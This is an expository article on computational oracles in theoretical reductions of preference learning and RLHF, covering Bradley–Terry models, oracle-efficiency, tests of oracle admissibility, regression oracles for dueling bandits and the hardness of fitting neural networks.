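# Admissible Computational Oracles in Reductions of Preference Learning

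## What does it mean to reduce preference learning to an oracle?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to fine-tune language models, trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs instead of a hand-written scoring rule. Theorems about RLHF typically guarantee that an algorithm finds a nearly optimal model after a bounded number of human judgments. Many of these theorems assume an oracle, a subroutine that the algorithm can call and whose running time the analysis does not count. Such a guarantee is useful in practice only if someone can build the oracle, or something close enough to it.

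### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model receives a prompt x and produces a response y. Because it picks its words partly at random, theorists treat it as a policy π, a rule that gives each response a probability π(y|x). Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions from written examples. People then compare its responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking contains 6 to 36 pairs.

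Why ask for comparisons and not for marks out of ten? People's absolute ratings are noisy and one person's scale differs from another's, as Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, point out, while choosing between two options is easier and gives a steadier signal. The price is that each answer carries a single bit. To get from bits to a score, most of the literature assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward r and

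P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, and no amount of comparison data can reveal the overall level of the rewards.

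The learner has a reward class, a set of candidate reward functions such as all the settings of a neural network's weights. It picks the candidate under which the recorded labels are most probable. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this maximum-likelihood fit as the prevalent approach. The result is a reward model, and the last stage trains the policy to score well on it without straying too far from where it began:

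maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from the new policy. Suppose the new policy keeps only the highest-reward responses that make up half of the reference policy's probability, and doubles the probability of each. The penalty is then β·log 2, or about 0.69β, so the change is worth making if it raises the average reward by more than that. The coefficient β therefore determines how much extra reward is needed to justify a given departure from π_ref.

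Without the penalty, the optimal policy can be absurd. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward for safety, whose maximizer tends to avoid answering at all. The penalty also limits the harm from a reward model that is wrong about unfamiliar responses, which is why the InstructGPT team added it. Preferences don't determine the overall level of the reward, but this does no harm here because adding a constant to the reward changes the objective equally for every policy and leaves the best policy the same.

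### Reductions and oracle-efficiency

A reduction solves one problem by calling a solver for another. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) introduces the idea with the textbook case in machine learning, sorting examples into k classes with yes-or-no classifiers. Each classifier is trained to predict whether an example belongs to one particular class, and the sorter chooses a class for which the prediction is yes. If the classifiers err at an average rate of ε, the sorter errs at a rate of at most (k − 1)ε. With ten classes and 1% error per classifier, that is at most 9%.

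The theorem takes the 1% as given. It does not cover how long the classifiers take to train or whether any training procedure would get them to 1%. Noisy labels may make 1% impossible for any classifier, so later reductions use regret instead, which is a predictor's loss minus the smallest achievable loss.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) reduces learning from comparisons to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a numerical reward for each attempt at a task. The reduction puts an interface between the learner and the people who compare attempts. When the learner requests the reward for an attempt, the interface checks whether all the reward functions that still fit the labels give roughly the same value. If they do, the interface returns that value. If they don't, it asks people to compare the attempt several times with one fixed attempt,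 which supplies the zero point that comparisons lack, and converts the share of wins into a number.

Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it can run with polynomially many basic operations and oracle calls, meaning that their number grows like a fixed power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, count each call as taking time proportional to the length of its query, so an algorithm can't qualify as efficient if it passes the oracle an exponentially long dataset. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) states that an algorithm calling several different oracles runs in polynomial time if all of them do. If one of them needed exponential time, the algorithm would still be oracle-efficient, but it would be too slow to run on any sizable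 problem.

Theorists reduce preference learning to an oracle because learning over a rich class takes far less data than computation. In many guarantees for finite classes, the data requirement depends on the class only through the logarithm of its size. A class of 2^100 reward functions then contributes a factor of only about 69, but searching it one function at a time takes 2^100 steps. Dann and colleagues were responding to algorithms that learned from modest amounts of data but had to check every candidate function to eliminate the bad ones.

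For classes as rich as neural networks, researchers often cannot prove that the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time. In practice, though, gradient descent usually finds a good fit. Rohatgi and Foster treat this as the field's working hypothesis. Researchers assume that the supervised-learning step works, since experience suggests that it often does, and prove results about the rest of the algorithm. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that many existing learning programs approximate an oracle that returns the best predictor in a class, so a programmer can implement the reduction at once.

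This division of labor is reasonable, but it makes the label "oracle-efficient" rather uninformative by itself. Rohatgi and Foster complain that reinforcement learning researchers have mostly used the label as a yes-or-no test to separate reasonable algorithms from exhaustive search, even though much depends on which oracle an algorithm assumes.

### A person, a solver and a sampler

The word "oracle" can be confusing in this literature. Kaufmann and colleagues use it for the human labeler. Wang and colleagues call the same person a "comparison oracle", and *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) has a "preference oracle" that returns a label. A human comparison is data that costs money and takes patience to collect, and a faster computer does not make it cheaper.

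In other reductions, the oracle is a solver, software that takes data or a function and returns an optimum. Xiong and colleagues assume a "policy improvement oracle" that maximizes the KL-regularized objective exactly. They say they introduce it to set the computational difficulty aside for the moment. The exact maximizer, the Gibbs policy, is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

Finally, the oracle can be a sampler. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) lets the algorithm access the language model only by sampling responses. Its weak sampling oracle draws only from the reference policy, while its strong one can draw from any policy in the class.

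"Query complexity" is therefore also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues use it to mean the total number of calls to human evaluators. Foster and colleagues separately count requests for feedback (T_data) and calls to the sampler (T_comp), and they use the sampler count as a proxy for the amount of computation. The two counts are equal in a simple algorithm that draws two responses per prompt and gets feedback on both. If the algorithm instead draws a thousand responses per prompt and shows a labeler two of them, it requests the same amount of feedback but calls the sampler 500 times as often.

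In the interface of Wang and colleagues, the number of human queries does not grow with the number of attempts the ordinary algorithm makes, which is attractive if labels are the scarce resource. But for each new attempt, the interface has to search the reward class for the largest disagreement among all the reward functions that still fit the labels, and the query complexity does not include this search.

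A count of solver calls is incomplete without the accuracy each call must reach, so *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) records both the number of calls to a supervised-learning oracle and the strictest accuracy any call requires.

Four computational oracles recur in theorems that bear on preference learning:

| Oracle | Input | Output | Step of RLHF it stands for |
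|---|---|---|---|
| Square-loss regression | Prompts and responses with numerical outcomes, as one dataset or one example at a time | Predictions whose squared error is close to that of the best function in the reward class | Fitting the reward when feedback is numerical |
| Maximum likelihood | Human comparisons and a reward class | The reward function in the class that makes the labels most probable | Training the reward model |
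| KL-regularized policy optimization | A reward function, π_ref and β | The Gibbs policy | Training the policy against the reward model |
| Sampling | A prompt and, for the strong oracle, a policy from the class | One random response | Generating text |

Regression and likelihood oracles are less distinct than they appear in the table. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) defines a regression oracle that predicts each outcome before seeing it and is then scored by squared error. Deb and colleagues use the same format for comparisons but with logistic loss, which is the negative log-likelihood under a Bradley–Terry model.

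### Where the calls fall in a training loop

Xiong and colleagues analyze a loop that resembles what developers do. The teams behind Claude and LLaMA2, they note, went around it about once a week, collecting new comparisons on their latest models each time. Stripped to essentials, one round goes like this:

1. **Fit the reward.** The algorithm hands all the comparisons so far to the maximum-likelihood oracle and gets back a reward function. With numerical scores in place of comparisons, a square-loss regression oracle would do this job.
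2. **Compute the policy.** It hands that reward function, together with π_ref and β, to the policy-optimization oracle and gets back a Gibbs policy.
3. **Sample two responses.** For each of m new prompts it draws one response from the new policy and one from a second policy, which may be π_ref itself. Each draw is a call to the sampling oracle. The draw from the new policy requires the strong version, unless the algorithm has some way to imitate the new policy using draws from π_ref.
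4. **Ask for a comparison.** A person says which response is better, and the label joins the dataset. No computational oracle is involved.

Over T rounds with m prompts each, the algorithm makes T calls to fit a reward, T calls to optimize a policy, 2mT calls to the sampler and mT requests for human labels. Ten rounds of a thousand prompts require 10 reward fits, 10 policy optimizations, 20,000 samples and 10,000 labels. The few reward fits and policy optimizations still matter because each is a training run on a large neural network, while each sample is one response from an existing model.

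The number of solver calls also depends on which steps the theorist groups into a single call. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes as a standard alternative for open-weight models, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In the loop above, it merges fitting the reward and computing the policy into one optimization. This reduces the solver calls per round from two to one, but does not necessarily reduce the total computation.

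The loop uses only its best estimate of the reward, but many algorithms with guarantees also correct for uncertainty. One such correction is optimism, which scores a response by the highest reward that any function in the confidence set gives it. The confidence set contains the reward functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. If the learner can still collect comparisons, optimism leads it to try responses whose rewards are uncertain, and the new labels show whether the high scores were right.

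Pessimism means scoring a response by the lowest reward consistent with the data. A learner with a fixed dataset uses it to avoid responses that look good only because nobody has compared anything like them.

In one of Xiong and colleagues' versions, the pessimistic algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the fitted reward and passes the result to the same policy-optimization oracle as before. Optimistic algorithms often search over reward functions and policies together, a request not listed in the table. Some learners need neither pessimism nor optimism. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Wu and colleagues that a greedy learner, which acts on its best guess, has regret of order log T under the KL-regularized objective, the same order as methods that use confidence sets.

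## By what tests can an oracle be called admissible?

Suppose an oracle takes a set of human comparisons and returns the best policy. A preference learning algorithm then only has to call the oracle once and output the result. This algorithm is oracle-efficient by definition, but it explains nothing because the oracle solves the whole problem. Milder versions of this fault are harder to spot. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) compares several reinforcement learning problems and observes that a strong enough oracle would make all of them look equally tractable. With no oracle, problems that differ in difficulty can look equally intractable. A useful oracle falls between these extremes, and theorists have four main tests for finding one.

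### Solvability

The most lenient test is whether the oracle has a polynomial-time implementation for at least one useful class. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) includes this test in its account of oracle efficiency, under which people should be able to approximate an oracle reasonably well in practice and implement it efficiently in special cases such as tabular and linear classes. A tabular class stores a separate number for every possible input, and a linear class scores an input by a weighted sum of known features. Square-loss regression passes easily because the best table entry is the average of the labels for that input, and the best linear weights solve a system of linear equations.

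Dann and colleagues show that even this lenient test can reject something. They allow three oracles: least squares, linear programming over value functions, and cost-sensitive classification, which picks a policy given the cost of every action in every recorded situation. All three run in polynomial time in the tabular case. For classification, one can add up each action's recorded costs in each situation and choose the action with the lowest total.

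Dann and colleagues studied OLIVE, then the only algorithm known to learn from a polynomial amount of data in their general setting. OLIVE repeatedly searches for the value function and policy with the highest predicted return among those that fit all the data so far. Dann and colleagues proved that this search is NP-hard even for tables, so a polynomial-time method for it would imply P = NP, which almost no complexity theorist expects. The three oracles run in polynomial time on tables, so OLIVE would too if it needed only polynomially many calls to them. OLIVE therefore can't be oracle-efficient unless P = NP, and adding further oracles doesn't help if they are also easy for tables.

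An oracle can also pass the test for more interesting classes than tables. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses an oracle that finds the action with the highest linear score, and notes that it runs in polynomial time for problems such as assignment. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to assign 20 workers to 20 jobs, so the oracle is much faster than enumerating them.

Solvability can be a misleading test because the easy class may have little to do with the intended one. A table of rewards for 100-token responses, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, has roughly 10^470 entries for each prompt, so an algorithm polynomial in the size of that table is useless. Linear classes are more realistic, but their guarantees don't automatically carry over to neural networks. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying linear-model bounds to arbitrary deep-network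 features breaks the bounds' assumptions and can produce misleading confidence.

### Necessity

A stricter test is whether any algorithm for the target problem could also be used to solve the oracle's problem. If so, assuming the oracle adds no restriction, because the target problem could not be solved unless the oracle's problem could be too.

*Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) provides a clear example. A commuter picks a route every morning and learns the travel time on every road only in the evening. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the map, so keeping a score for each one is impractical. Always taking the route with the lowest total time so far can also do badly. With two routes whose times alternate between 0 and 1, the route with the lowest total can be the slow one every day, so the commuter averages 1 while either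 route alone averages about 1/2.

Kalai and Vempala add a random number to each road's total before computing the shortest route. For a map with m roads and n junctions, the commuter's expected total time is then at most

(1 + ε)·(time of the best fixed route) + O(mn log n)/ε.

The algorithm needs to call an ordinary shortest-path solver once a day. Conversely, any efficient learner for the daily problem yields a nearly optimal shortest-path solver. If travel times are the same every day, the learner's average time must approach that of the best route, so at least one of the routes it picks is nearly shortest.

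An oracle is necessary for a task if any efficient solver for the task can be converted into an efficient implementation of the oracle. It is sufficient if some efficient algorithm solves the task by calling the oracle. It is minimal if it is both necessary and sufficient.

Rohatgi and Foster describe a conversion from regression to reinforcement learning, which makes regression necessary for reinforcement learning. The regression dataset has inputs x with labels y that are 0 or 1. The reinforcement learning algorithm sees an input, chooses a guess a between 0 and 1, and receives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − (a − y)². The policy with the highest expected reward guesses the average label for each input, so a nearly optimal policy is an accurate predictor.

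An oracle that a learner needs may still be far from enough to make learning efficient. Kalai and Vempala relied on a route's travel time being the sum of the times on its roads. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, dropped that assumption and gave the learner an oracle that finds the best of N options in hindsight in constant time. They proved that an online learner still needs about √N steps, while learning from independent examples takes about log N. If N = 2^100, that is roughly 10^15 steps compared with about 100, ignoring constants.

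The oracle that returns the best policy is minimal, because one call to it solves the task and any solver for the task can implement it. Any two minimal oracles for the same task can simulate each other, because each one solves the task and a solver for the task can implement the other. Minimality is informative only if the oracle's problem is simpler to state and to work on than the task. The oracles that Rohatgi and Foster consider meet this condition because they perform regression on a fixed set of labeled examples and leave the exploration to the algorithm.

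### Resemblance to practice

Dann and colleagues assume an oracle for cost-sensitive classification, although the problem is NP-hard in the worst case. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because the problem reduces to binary classification, for which many practical algorithms exist.

Golowich and colleagues defend the field's working hypothesis that supervised learning is tractable, even though complexity theory suggests that learning neural networks is intractable in general. They argue that a proof that reinforcement learning is hard only because supervised learning is hard does not address the obstacle practitioners face. By the same standard, they are wary of oracles for min-max problems, which minimize over one set of variables while maximizing over another, because these problems have theoretical and practical difficulties that plain minimization avoids.

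An oracle should resemble practice in its accuracy as well as its type. VALOR, Dann and colleagues' algorithm, needs each oracle call to come within about ε²/(MH³) of the optimum, where M bounds the number of hidden states at each step, H is the number of steps and ε is the final error allowed. For M = 100, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10^-7, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Practitioners train classifiers, but they rarely have any assurance that the average cost is within 10^-7 of the best possible.

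Admissibility also depends on the inputs, because a reduction may construct problems that practitioners have never encountered. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (2016) points out that adding separate random noise to every action, as Kalai and Vempala do, creates problems that an ordinary offline optimizer may not be able to handle. Its algorithm instead builds the noise from a smaller set of shared random variables.

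### Counting calls as a measure of cost

Researchers in classical optimization theory count how often an algorithm requests a function's value or slope at a chosen point. A lower bound on that count holds however fast the computer is. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (Foster, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to learning. The learner sees the inputs, but instead of the outcomes it receives a sequence of fitted functions from a black-box estimator. It has to predict well on new inputs that may look nothing like the old ones.

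They prove that such a learner can achieve nearly optimal error for any finite class, but under standard complexity conjectures, no polynomial-time learner can achieve even non-trivial error in general. They call a learner oracle-efficient if its error is low, whatever its running time, which differs from how Dann and colleagues used the term. The number of oracle calls can measure how much information an algorithm needs without measuring how long it runs.

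The count tracks running time only if each call takes about the same time and the work between calls takes little. Kalai and Vempala give an example where a lower count does save work. A lazy version of their algorithm has the same expected performance on any sequence of losses fixed in advance, but calls the solver about √T times in T rounds instead of T times. Over a million rounds, that is roughly a thousand calls, ignoring factors that depend on the problem's size. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) likewise treats frequent calls as a computational burden that can make an algorithm impractical. The one-call algorithm has the lowest possible count but saves no work, because its single call does the whole task.

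### The fine print

Two theorems can both assume "a regression oracle" but require it to solve problems of very different difficulty. The difficulty depends largely on the data the oracle must handle. Rohatgi and Foster distinguish optimization oracles, which must find the best fit to any dataset, from learning oracles, which need to work only on independent examples whose labels follow some member of the class.

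The gap can be large for linear threshold rules, which label a point by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. If the average label depends only on the side, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict it, even when individual labels are noisy. Without that condition, finding a rule nearly as accurate as the best one is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Human comparisons can easily fall into the harder case. Suppose two-thirds of labelers prefer response A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No reward function produces these preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, so a learning oracle's guarantee no longer applies. An optimization oracle would still have to return the best available fit. Independence can also fail, because a training loop chooses which responses to compare based on earlier labels. Hazan and Koren cite Blum's 1990 result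 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some class is easy to learn from random examples but hard to learn when they arrive in an arbitrary order.

Oracles also differ in the form of their answers. A proper oracle must return a member of the class, such as a neural network with a specified architecture. An improper one may return any program that scores responses quickly, such as the average of several networks. According to Rohatgi and Foster, proper learning is NP-hard for many classes, while complexity theorists think improper learning is unlikely to be NP-hard. Proper oracles are also unlikely to pass the necessity test, because a reinforcement learning algorithm can output policies of any form, and a predictor built from them need not belong to the specified class.

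Small errors in an oracle's answers can also ruin a guarantee. If the offline solver in Kalai and Vempala's method returns answers that cost up to α times the optimum, the best general guarantee they could give worsens by a factor of α^T over T rounds. With α = 1.01, that factor is about 21,000 after a thousand rounds. Hazan, Hu and colleagues later solved this problem with a different reduction, which achieves nearly optimal regret with an approximate solver and logarithmically many calls per round. A theorem that assumes an exact oracle may therefore still hold for an approximate one, but this requires a separate proof.

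Finally, the objective may be more complicated than a simple loss. The supervised-learning oracle of Huang and colleagues minimizes a fixed loss, such as squared error, over a fixed class. They explicitly exclude constraints and nested optimization, where the class or the loss depends on the solution to another problem. Finding the reward function that best fits the comparisons meets their definition, but finding the policy with the highest reward under any function in the confidence set does not, even though both problems use the same data and reward class.

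### How strict should the standard be?

Dann and colleagues set the weakest test, and the best argument for it is that it still rejects OLIVE, which had looked like the leading candidate for a general method. But besides plain least squares, their test permits linear programs with constraints on the value functions, which Huang and colleagues would exclude.

Rohatgi and Foster seek the weakest oracle that suffices. A theorem that assumes a weaker oracle applies more widely and gives practitioners an easier subroutine to build. By this test, a proper or min-max oracle is inadmissible if improper regression would suffice. That would count against most earlier work on the problem they study. They found only one previous algorithm that avoids a proper oracle when the learner cannot return to earlier states.

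The strictest view is that only end-to-end running time counts. In *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) complain that much of reinforcement learning theory relies on oracles that are hard to implement. They study agents that can't see the full state of their environment. One earlier algorithm assumed an oracle that takes all the models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one and finds the one with the highest predicted reward. Golowich and colleagues replaced this intractable search with a different way to explore. Their algorithm calls no oracle and runs in quasipolynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial, provided that observations reveal enough about the hidden state. The strongest argument for the strict view is that refusing the oracle led them to a better algorithm.

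The drawback of this test is that little passes it. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that few models beyond tabular and linear ones have efficient end-to-end algorithms. Recent work such as *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) still concerns restricted settings, in this case a linear class and actions with fixed outcomes. Golowich and the same two colleagues argued in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that an analysis without oracles would miss real differences between environments. Those where actions have predictable effects would count as no more tractable than those where they don't, although regression is enough to solve the former.

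For reward models built from neural networks, the end-to-end standard would reject nearly every existing guarantee, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The search for the weakest sufficient oracle is more useful there, as long as the oracle also resembles something that practitioners run. For any oracle in a theorem about preference learning, the tests come down to these questions:

1. For which reward or policy classes does a polynomial-time implementation exist, and could any of them describe a language model's responses?
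2. Would an efficient solver for the preference-learning task also yield the oracle, or is the oracle's problem harder than the task?
3. Do practitioners run something like it, on similar data and to similar accuracy?
4. How many calls does the algorithm make, how large is each one, and how much work happens between them?
5. Must the oracle handle arbitrary data, or only independent comparisons that some reward function in the class explains?
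6. Must its answer belong to the class?
7. Does the guarantee survive an approximate answer?
8. Is the objective a fixed loss, or does it contain constraints or a second optimization problem?

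## What does a square-loss regression oracle assume?

Some theorems assume an offline version of the square-loss regression oracle and others an online version. The online one is much harder to build.

### A batch or a stream

An offline oracle takes a batch of independent examples from one distribution and returns a single predictor f̂. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, require that with high probability

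E[(f̂(x, y) − f*(x, y))²] ≤ ε,

where f* is the true reward function and the average runs over fresh examples from the same distribution. For a finite class F and n examples, ε can be about log|F|/n. With 2^100 functions and 100,000 examples, that is roughly 0.0007.

An online oracle receives examples one at a time and predicts each outcome before receiving it. Over T rounds, its total squared loss must be at most Reg(T) more than that of the best single function in the class F. This must hold for every sequence, even one from an adversary who watches the predictions and picks the next input to make them fail. For a finite class, Reg(T) can be as low as about log|F|, regardless of T.

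Any online oracle can be used as an offline one by giving it the batch one example at a time and averaging the predictors it produces. The reverse conversion fails. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 1,001 candidate functions. The true function outputs 0 everywhere, and each of the others outputs 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere. After inputs 1 to 499 have all appeared with outcome 0, the candidate that outputs 1 only on input 500 still fits perfectly, so an offline oracle may return it. If input 500 comes next, the prediction is wrong, and the same thing can happen on every input. A learner that predicts with the majority of the candidates that still fit makes at most one mistake, but it has to keep track of those candidates.

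Foster and colleagues proved that this is a general problem for learners that use only the latest fitted function. In the worst case, their errors grow with the number of functions in the class instead of its logarithm. Exponential weights, a standard online method, avoids this but stores one weight per function, which is infeasible for a class of 2^100. *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) calls the online oracle a "much stronger" assumption, since efficient and optimal algorithms exist for far fewer classes than in offline regression.

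They also show that a learner with numerical rewards can often do without it. Their algorithm fixes its rule for choosing actions, collects a batch of data under that rule, refits and repeats. If the prompts come independently from one distribution, each batch meets the offline oracle's requirements, and the algorithm achieves the best possible regret for general finite classes. This condition holds if a developer draws prompts at random from a fixed pool, but it may fail if users change their behavior in response to the model.

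### Turning comparisons into regression

People who compare responses don't supply numerical outcomes, so it isn't obvious what a regression oracle should predict. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, have it predict the comparison itself. Their learner receives a prompt x with K candidate responses, picks two and sees which one wins. In place of a reward class they use a class of pairwise preference functions, each of which gives every pair a number between −1 and 1:

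f(x)[a, b] = 2·P(a beats b) − 1.

The label is +1 if a wins and −1 if b wins. If a wins two-thirds of the time, the average label is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is f(x)[a, b]. The constant that minimizes average squared loss is the average label, so regression on these labels estimates f(x)[a, b], and therefore the preference probability.

The realizability assumption is that the true preference function belongs to the class. This doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model or any reward function. For example, a cycle in which two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A is a valid preference function, with entries of ±1/3.

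A cycle has no best response, so Saha and Krishnamurthy instead compare the learner with an opponent who knows the true preferences and picks a response to beat the learner's. The best-response regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the opponent's average advantage over the learner's two choices. If the learner always shows A, the opponent answers with C and has an advantage of 1/3. If the learner picks uniformly among the three responses, no answer has an advantage on average.

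### One round of the algorithm

Saha and Krishnamurthy call their algorithm MinMaxDB. Given a prompt with K candidates, it does the following:

1. **Predict.** It queries the online regression oracle for each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Reversing a pair flips the sign, so these predictions fill a whole K × K table Ŷ.
2. **Choose probabilities.** It finds a distribution p over the candidates such that, for every candidate i,

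   Σ_b Ŷ[i, b]·p[b] + 2/(γ·p[i]) ≤ 5K/γ.

3. **Compare.** It draws two candidates independently from p and shows them to a person.
4. **Update.** It passes the prompt, the pair and the label to the oracle.

The sum in step 2 is candidate i's predicted advantage over a random draw from p. If i looks likely to beat such a draw, the inequality can hold only if p[i] is fairly large. Even a candidate that looks certain to lose keeps a probability of at least 2/(5K + γ), so the learner still tests it occasionally. A larger γ reduces this exploration.

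Outside the oracle, the algorithm fills a table of predictions and solves K inequalities in K unknowns, without searching the preference class itself. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that a solution exists whatever the predictions are. The problem is convex, so standard methods solve it in time polynomial in K, and an approximate solution worsens the guarantee only by a constant factor. Four candidates require 6 predictions and 4 inequalities, while a thousand require 499,500 predictions and 1,000 inequalities, which is still feasible.

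The choice of p ensures that each round's regret is at most γ/4 times the expected squared prediction error on the compared pair, plus 5K/γ. The oracle keeps the total prediction error below Reg(T). Setting γ = √(20KT/Reg(T)) balances the two contributions and gives

regret ≤ √(5·K·T·Reg(T)), provided that T ≥ 4K·Reg(T).

With four candidates, a class of 2^100 functions and a million rounds, exponential weights has Reg(T) of at most 2·log|F|, or about 139, so the regret is at most about 53,000, or 0.053 per round. At that rate, the opponent would win about 52.6% of comparisons. Before this result, the efficient algorithm's regret grew like T^(2/3), and the algorithm with √T regret was computationally intractable.

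The proof requires only that the predictions stay close to the true preferences on the pairs that come up, which is weaker than the full online guarantee. The pairs may be arbitrary, but the labels come from people whose average preferences the class can express.

Realizability is harder to give up. Suppose A always beats B and ties with C, while B and C are nearly equal. To find out exactly how C compares with B, the learner has to keep showing B, which loses to A every time. Without realizability, all known oracle-efficient algorithms for numerical rewards estimate every policy's regret to a certain accuracy. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that estimating regret this accurately from comparisons makes the learner's own regret grow in proportion to T. They leave open whether another approach could work.

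### How many responses can it choose among?

The regret bound grows with √K, so going from 4 candidates to 400 makes it ten times larger. In the example above, the bound would be about 0.53 per round, which would let the opponent win about 76% of comparisons. If K counted all roughly 10^470 possible 100-token responses, the bound would be meaningless and the table in step 1 would be impossible to fill.

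For a language model, K therefore has to be the length of a short list that some other procedure has sampled. The regret is then relative to the best response on that list. If all the candidates on it are bad, the algorithm can have zero regret and still show people bad responses.

Extra structure can remove the dependence on the number of actions, K, at least for numerical rewards. Qin and Zhang replace K with d if, for each prompt, the reward depends on a weighted sum of d known features. Without such features, they replace K with 1/h by comparing the learner only with policies that give no response more than 1/h times its probability under some base distribution. If the base distribution is π_ref, this caps the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability of a response and the reference policy's. *Interactive Machine Learning* describes algorithms for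 similar settings whose computation also does not depend on K, and reports tests on datasets with millions of actions. Extending these results to comparisons would take further proof.

### Which classes can a computer fit?

Linear classes pass the solvability test easily. With n examples, d features and a small regularization constant λ, the best weights are

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X holds the features, Y the labels and I is the identity matrix. Forming XᵀX takes about nd² operations and solving the resulting system about d³. For n = 100,000 and d = 1,000, that is 10^11 + 10^9 operations, about a second on a processor that does a hundred billion operations per second. Nearly all the time goes into forming XᵀX. A new comparison changes that matrix by about d² = one million operations, so the algorithm doesn't have to reread the old data.

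Linear classes also have an efficient online method, with Reg(T) of about d·log(T/d), so the amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle than the computation. With 1,000 features, four candidates and 100,000 comparisons, the regret bound is about 0.96 per round, close to the worst possible value of 1. Reducing it to about 0.14 takes ten million comparisons.

Fitting neural networks is far harder. Their usual building block is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, w·x). The results below all concern finding the weights with the smallest squared error on a given dataset. They come from *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) and *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026), which also surveys earlier work.

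| Network | Data | Finding the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear units, consecutive layers fully connected | Arbitrary | Polynomial time (a form of linear regression) |
| Linear units, arbitrary connections | Arbitrary | As hard as solving general systems of polynomial inequalities |
| One ReLU | Arbitrary | NP-hard |
| One ReLU | Some ReLU fits with zero error | Polynomial time |
| Sum of k ReLUs, for any fixed k ≥ 2 | Some such sum fits with zero error | NP-hard |
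| ReLU network of fixed size, each hidden unit feeding at most one other | Arbitrary | Polynomial time |

A single ReLU is easy to fit when a perfect fit exists because each example then becomes a linear constraint. A positive label y requires w·x = y, and a label of 0 requires w·x ≤ 0. Linear programming finds weights that satisfy all of these constraints. If some labels are wrong, fitting also requires choosing which constraints to violate, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of examples. Fitting two ReLUs also requires determining how much each unit contributes to each label, which is hard even if every label is correct.

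Regression can still be slow when a small error is allowed. For a single ReLU with bounded weights, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within ε of the smallest average squared error in time 2^(O(1/ε²)), times a polynomial in the size of the data. They show that a proper method, which must return a ReLU, can't do much better under a new but plausible hypothesis about finding dense parts of graphs. An improper method takes only 2^(O(1/ε)). At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these exponential terms are 2^100 for the proper method and 2^10 for the improper one.

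The zero-error cases in the table don't apply to preference data either. A sample of human comparisons almost never has a perfect fit, because two people can label the same pair differently. Realizability in Saha and Krishnamurthy's sense requires only that the average labels follow some function in the class, so it can hold even when the optimizer has to fit many conflicting labels.

### Learning without optimizing

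A linear preference function has an awkward flaw. It can output 1.3, which would mean that a wins 115% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(x, y), then

P(a beats b) = σ(w·z), where z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b).

Putting the logistic function σ inside the squared loss makes the loss non-convex in w. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, prove that n examples with d features can produce ⌊n/d⌋^d separate local minima. One of their illustrations has 25 minima from 10 examples with two features. For 100 examples with ten features, the formula gives ten billion. These minima arise because σ flattens out. When w·z is large, changing w hardly changes the loss on that example, so the minima that other examples create remain when the losses are added together. Gradient descent can stop in one of these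 minima or move very slowly across a plateau.

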